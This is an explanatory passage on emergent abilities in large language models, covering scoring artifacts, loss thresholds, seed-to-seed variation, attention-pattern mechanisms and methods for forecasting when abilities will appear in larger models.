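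An ability can appear suddenly and still be predictable from the loss. Suppose three models, each twice as large as the last, have a loss per token of 1.8, 1.2 and 0.8 on five-token answers. Their accuracies are about 0.01%, 0.2% and 1.8%, so all three would seem to fail on a small test. But the loss falls by a third with each doubling, so after two more doublings it should be about 0.36, which gives an accuracy of 17%. After another two it should be 0.16, which gives 45%.

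Such forecasts become less reliable as answers get longer. If the forecast loss is off by 0.02 per token, the predicted accuracy for an answer of L tokens is off by a factor of exp(0.02·L). The error is about 10% for five tokens, but for 200 tokens it is a factor of about 55, enough to confuse a model that almost never succeeds with one that often does. The model size at which a long task becomes feasible can therefore be quite uncertain even when the loss is smooth and well measured.

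Abilities that grow gradually can still be unpredictable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) pooled existing data on how task performance changes with scale and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. The remaining cases included some emergent abilities, but also tasks on which performance fell as models grew. Small changes to an experiment could alter the whole pattern. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), choosing the metric carefully reduces this irregularity but does not eliminate it.

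Wei's main objection to the measurement argument is that partial credit doesn't reflect what people want from a model. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is no use to them. This is right about usefulness, and it applies even more to long tasks. As with long multiplication, a small improvement in the accuracy of each step can let a system finish a job it couldn't finish before, so its usefulness to people can increase suddenly.

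But the objection does not rebut the claim about prediction. A forecaster who cares only about exact answers can still use the number of wrong tokens to estimate when models will start to produce them. Wei accepts this, and says that a smooth substitute would be very significant if it let people predict the score they care about, but in 2023 Wei had seen no substantial evidence that one could. None of the three tests by Schaeffer and colleagues provided such evidence, because they rescored existing models and did not forecast the accuracy of a larger one.

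The computer scientist Tianshi Li told Quanta Magazine that the Stanford paper does not explain how to tell beforehand which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when. With arithmetic, the steps are known and anyone can count correct digits. Windows on Theory argues that for many real tasks nobody knows how to break the work into simpler parts with predictable success rates, especially before a model has done it. Carrying out a fraud, for example, might require persuasion, planning and technical skill in proportions that no one can state in advance.

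*AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, went further than the paper. It concluded that people need not worry about stumbling on artificial general intelligence by accident, and quoted Schaeffer as saying that "we should be able to see it coming". The paper says that some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages and that nothing in it rules out real ones.

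Predicting a dangerous ability would require a suitable graded measure, enough test questions to detect very low success rates, and a series of smaller models to test. Someone would also have to think of testing for that ability. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* reports that GPT-3's capacity to reason better by writing out its steps was discovered only several months after the model's wide public release.

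## Whether the jumps survive better measurement

Strict scoring can make gradual progress look sudden, but this does not show how many of the reported jumps it explains. Researchers have since rescored models with continuous measures, trained hundreds of copies of the same network, and examined the inside of models as an ability appears. Several jumps still appear in these tests, and some of these have become easier to forecast.

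### In-context learning as an explanation

Many of the abilities Wei and colleagues listed appeared on tests whose prompts contain a few worked examples. A high score on such a test could come from the ability being tested or from in-context learning, a general skill at picking up tasks from examples. In 2023, Lu and colleagues argued that in-context learning accounts for most supposedly emergent abilities, and that memory and knowledge of language account for the rest.

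To separate these explanations, Lu and colleagues removed the examples from the prompts. According to Berti and colleagues, the study covered 22 tasks and models from four families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon). Without examples, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. One exception, Hindu Knowledge, asks for facts that a model can remember from its training data. The other, Nonsense Word Grammar, tests grammar rather than reasoning. Lu and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on instructions paired with good answers, generally raised scores, but they concluded that it did not produce genuine reasoning.

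This explains the abilities more than it refutes them. A large GPT-3 model can add three-digit numbers after seeing a few sums in the prompt, while a small one given the same sums can't. If the difference is that the large model learns better from examples, then dozens of apparent jumps may really be one, but that one still came with scale. The finding also does little to ease concerns about dangerous abilities, since any user can put examples in a prompt. And removing the examples no longer removes the ability, since people now routinely get correct answers to hard problems from a plain request.

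A later experiment shows how much a test score can depend on in-context learning. Elhady and colleagues continued training Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, in two versions, one on Basque text alone and the other on Basque with 20% English. Both ended up predicting new Basque text about equally well, but the version with English gained eight points on multiple-choice tests between steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other's score never rose sharply. The researchers then tested in-context learning with wordless puzzles, such as picking the largest number in a list after seeing a few solved cases. Within 2,000 steps, the Basque-only version had lost nearly all of this skill, while the other had kept over 94% of it.

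### Scores plotted against the loss

Model size is a poor basis for comparing models trained on different amounts of data. A LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects, although its training took less computation. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) therefore plotted test scores against pretraining loss in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested them on twelve datasets about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch on different amounts of text.

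Small and large models that had reached the same loss scored about the same. On eight of the twelve tests, scores rose steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), scores stayed at chance until the loss had fallen to about 2.2, then began to climb. A loss of 2.2 means that the model gives the correct token a typical probability of 11%.

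To check whether right-or-wrong scoring had caused the flat stretch, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The probability of the correct answer also stayed at chance until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score did improve earlier, but they argue that this improvement means little. If a model gives each of four options 25% on every question, its squared errors add up to a Brier score of

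0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

A model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 0 when A is right and 2 when it is wrong, for an average of 1.5. Switching to equal probabilities for all four options halves that average without any knowledge of the questions. Only scores below 0.75 show that a model has learned something about the questions, and the models did not score below 0.75 until they passed the threshold.

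The same objection weakens some of the best evidence for the metric argument, the LaMDA results in which rescoring by Brier score had removed the jumps. Du and colleagues calculate that only the largest LaMDA model did better than chance on those tasks, though they had to assume that the Stanford team divided each score by the number of options. If they are right, the rescored curves are still smooth, but the smaller models may have improved steadily only by spreading their guesses more evenly.

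On MMLU and C-Eval, the curve still has a kink under other measures, but no leap. Scores stay flat while the loss is above 2.2, then climb gradually as it falls further. This worries forecasters, because someone who had only models above that threshold would see a flat line whichever measure they used. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found the same pattern in a different family of models, using a probability-based measure on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Du's team did not rescore GSM8K, where the model has to get a whole solution right, so strict scoring could still explain the flat stretch there.

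The 2.2 figure does not carry over to other models, because loss depends on the tokenizer and the training text. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites evidence that models with equal loss have equal abilities, even if their architectures differ, provided that they learned from the same data. The two Basque models learned from different data, so they show where this rule stops applying and do not refute it.

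One proposed explanation for the threshold is that a flat score can hide opposite trends. Berti and colleagues describe how Wu and Lo sorted MMLU questions into ten groups by difficulty. As models grew, they got worse at hard questions before getting better, while on easy questions they got better, then briefly worse, then better again. The two trends roughly cancelled out until both turned upwards, and the total score then rose quickly.

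Another idea is that a network has limited capacity and spends it where it lowers the loss most. Gu and colleagues, in the same review, mixed invented biographies into web text. Below a critical share of biographies, a model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above it, the model learned them. The change was just as sharp in the loss on the biographies, so scoring can't explain it. Their theory is that a model of size M learns a fact only if the fact's frequency in the data exceeds a threshold proportional to

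M^−(1 + α),

where α is the exponent in the scaling law for web text. If α is 0.3, doubling the model lets it learn facts about 2.5 times rarer. A set of equally rare facts would then go from unlearned to learned at about the same model size.

### Why one training run can jump when the average does not

A number called the seed determines a model's random starting weights and the random order in which it sees the training data. Because training is expensive, most studies of scale train only one model per size, so their results can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026; not the team that trained models on letter puzzles) measured how much results vary with the seed. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for every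 model size. The models wrote their answers backwards, starting with the units, and markers in the text showed which digits belonged together.

At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that could handle the longer sums and one that could not. To see how this affects a graph, suppose that successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 5%, and larger models succeed more often.

| Model size | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
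|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (%) | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Average score over many runs (%) | 13.5 | 30.5 | 47.5 | 64.5 | 81.5 |
| Scores with one run per size (%) | 5 | 5 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The average score rises in even steps with model size. But someone who trains one model per size has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump from 5% to 90%. Otherwise, the scores mostly go up and down.

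The real results looked similar. The most common score jumped at a certain width or depth, while the average rose more smoothly. The share of runs scoring above 20% also rose gradually, as did the average score of those runs, except for a sharper rise between two and three layers. Highly successful runs first appeared quite suddenly, at three layers or at two attention heads per layer, which Zhao and colleagues take to be the minimum capacity for the task. The model had to be larger before most runs succeeded. The size at which one model suddenly succeeds can therefore be well above the smallest size at which success is possible.

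The runs still split into two clusters when the researchers replaced exact-match scoring with the highest loss on any token of the answer, averaged over the test sums, so exact-match scoring did not cause the split. A single model's jump can therefore be real even though the underlying chance of success changes smoothly. The split also suggests a new explanation for curves that fall before they rise. In a counting task with 250 seeds per size, the average score fell over a range of widths because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving.

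In another of their experiments, chance determined which of two rules a model learned. Small language models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both rules: move the main auxiliary verb to the front, or move whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where only the first gives correct English. In one setup, they trained 80 six-layer models on the same data, which included a particular mix of other sentences, and changed only the random seed. Most of the models scored 100% on sentences where the rules differ, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule.

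Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would cost far too much, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random weights, and trained it further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most models scored close to 0%. With 10%, the models split into one cluster near 0% and another at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all of them scored around chance or better. A model three times as large did so every time with only 10%. The split at 10% also appeared in the loss and was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

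This experiment is a weak stand-in for training from scratch. All 80 models shared every lower layer, including whatever those layers had learned in pretraining, so the experiment measures how reliably a network relearns to use what it already has. None of the mixtures restored the original model's full MMLU score. The two clusters also differ mainly in whether a model answers in the required format, since a model that picks one of the four options at random scores 25%. The experiment shows that luck can decide whether a model learns a format, which may well explain some jumps on MMLU, but it does not show that luck decides whether a large model learns to reason.

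According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang found no sharp transition on any of twelve tests, using public scores for 1,186 models on six tests and 4,569 models on six harder ones. This is good evidence that there is no universal size at which these abilities switch on. But a graph of many model families together should look gradual even if each family jumps at a different size, so the result is little help in predicting whether any one developer's next model will jump.

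### Attention patterns that a model learns suddenly

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues looked for what changes inside a model when an ability appears (*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, June 2026). They studied five sizes of Pythia, a set of open language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. The sizes ranged from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. For example, after the numbers 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8, the model should give 9.

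The smaller models never learned this with some random seeds, while the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned it with all ten. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied by seed. In each successful run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then shot up between one saved copy of the model and the next. Probability is continuous, so the scoring did not create this jump either.

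The jump coincided with a change in a few attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the model uses. Before the jump, these heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, one attended to the token just before the current one, and another found an earlier occurrence of the current token and copied what came next. The model needs both because the second head relies on the first to find the right place to copy from.

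To test whether these patterns caused the ability, Baherwani and colleagues transferred each head's attention pattern from the copy of the model saved just after the jump to the copy saved just before. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the right answer, then inserted the patterns of the top 16 together. The earlier copy could then do most of what the later one did, so the rest of the machinery must already have been in place, and only the right attention patterns were missing. They got similar results on three other tasks, including identifying who receives something in a sentence. But the two copies were usually only 1,000 steps apart in a training run of 143,000, so the experiment does not show that an ability stays latent for long. The tasks are also simple, and all the models are small.

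An artificial task shows why a network might learn such a pattern all at once. Each output was 1 if an odd number of three particular input bits were 1, and 0 otherwise, and the network had to discover which three of the 16 bits mattered. Knowing two of them doesn't help, because the third is equally likely to make the total odd or even, so the loss stays flat until the network finds all three. There are 560 ways to choose three bits from 16, but about 600 million ways to choose 16 from 32, and with 32 bits the networks learned only the simplest patterns within 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged the attention towards the right bits, networks learned the 16-bit task almost immediately. More attention heads also helped, perhaps because each one searches separately.

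Sudden steps like these can still add up to the smooth curves of scaling laws. Michaud and colleagues proposed that a language model learns a huge number of separate skills, each abruptly, and Baherwani and colleagues think their own results support this. For example, a model might learn 10,000 skills at random times during training, each lowering its average loss by 0.0001. It would learn about 100 of them in each hundredth of the training, so the loss would fall fairly steadily, by 0.01 each time, give or take 0.001.

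Some researchers think that only this kind of internal evidence can settle what counts as emergence. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argue that a graph of scores, smooth or abrupt, cannot settle this, because emergence in physics and biology means that a system has reorganised so that a simpler description now predicts its behaviour. Berti and colleagues adopt this standard and note that nobody has checked most of the 137 abilities on the 2022 list against it. The standard is sensible for science but matters less for safety, since a sudden dangerous ability would be a problem whether or not anyone could find a simple mechanism behind it.

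### Forecasting the scores of larger models

Even without any jump, the score on a multiple-choice test is hard to forecast, because it depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Schaeffer and colleagues found that these probabilities tend to rise together as models grow. This makes sense if a model first learns what kind of answer to give and only later which answer is correct. They suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question, but they did not test whether such forecasts work.

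Snell and colleagues avoid this problem by forecasting only when a score will leave chance. They noticed that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data makes it appear in weaker models still. They describe the score as

A · max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the pretraining loss, B is roughly the chance score, A is how fast the score climbs, and E is the loss at which it starts to climb. They fine-tune copies of a small model on different amounts of data, fit a curve to how E changes, and extend the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The result is a forecast for models without fine-tuning.

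On MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a grammar test, their forecasts of E were within 0.1 of the true loss, and often much closer. In some cases they could forecast from models trained with only a quarter of the computation the ability needed. An error of 0.1 can matter at that range. If the loss is 0.5 above its floor, and this excess is proportional to computation to the power −0.15, lowering the loss by 0.1 takes about 4.4 times the computation, which is more than the fourfold increase the forecast spans. The method also needs a few hundred fine-tuning examples of the task, and it is unclear whether fine-tuning brings out an ability that is already there or just speeds up its arrival.

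Other researchers have tried to forecast the score itself. Berti and colleagues report that Hu and colleagues let a model try each problem until it succeeds, which can detect success rates far too low for an ordinary test. But detecting a one-in-a-million success rate takes about a million attempts, and Hu and colleagues only tested models of up to 2.4 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues forecast the loss from the amount of computation, then the score from the loss. Their relative errors were about 5% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 10% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

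The longest forecast so far comes from van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, published in November. Small models score near zero on hard tests, which leaves no trend to extend, so the researchers made the tests easier by giving hints. One kind of hint shows the model the first part of a worked solution, and another shows the whole solution with some words hidden. A third mixes in the preferences of a stronger model, the teacher, each time the small model chooses a token. Accuracy rose smoothly with the size of the hint, and a bigger hint worked much like a bigger model. Apart from a floor and a ceiling, their formula for accuracy is

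σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃),

where C is the logarithm (base 10) of the training computation, H is the size of the hint, the β's are constants, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If β₁ were 1 and β₂ were 4, for example, raising H by 0.5 would help as much as 100 times the computation. The researchers fit the formula to small models with hints, then set H to zero to forecast a large model without them.

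Using a teacher that had the worked solutions, they forecast the GSM8K score of a model trained with 1,000 times as much computation as the largest model in the fit. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the true score, 25.9%. Fitting an ordinary curve to the same small models' scores gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models with up to a tenth of the target's computation only reduced the error to 12 points. Across several model families and three tests (GSM8K, the AIME competition and the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam), the teacher-based method had a median error of 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the ordinary method.

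Luck between runs also affects these forecasts. When van Adrichem and colleagues averaged over several seeds for nearly every amount of computation, their GSM8K forecasts were off by 3.3 points on average. With one seed each, the average error was 10.2 points. Developers who train only one model of each size can therefore expect much worse forecasts. No forecast of this kind can remove the luck in the large run, which a developer will usually do only once. If some runs of that size succeed and others fail, a forecast can at best give the chance of success.

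These errors are small for a school mathematics test but not for a rare and dangerous ability. A forecast that is off by 4 percentage points cannot distinguish a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts from one that succeeds once in 25. The hints also need correct solutions written in advance. The version with the teacher worked well only for Delphi, a family of open models built to study scaling and trained on a single data recipe. For the commercial-style chat models tested, the teachers referred to their hints in odd ways and the forecasts were poor.

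The fine-tuning and hinting methods were also tested mainly on models whose scores were already available. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, instead recorded every prediction before the data existed. Each prediction used an internal component that forms before an ability does to estimate when that ability would appear in a particular training run. In one artificial language, the component alone gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the ability could not develop. A stricter rule, which also required other parts of the mechanism, gave no false alarms and put the runs in exactly the right order. So far this works only for small models and for abilities whose internal mechanism researchers already understand.
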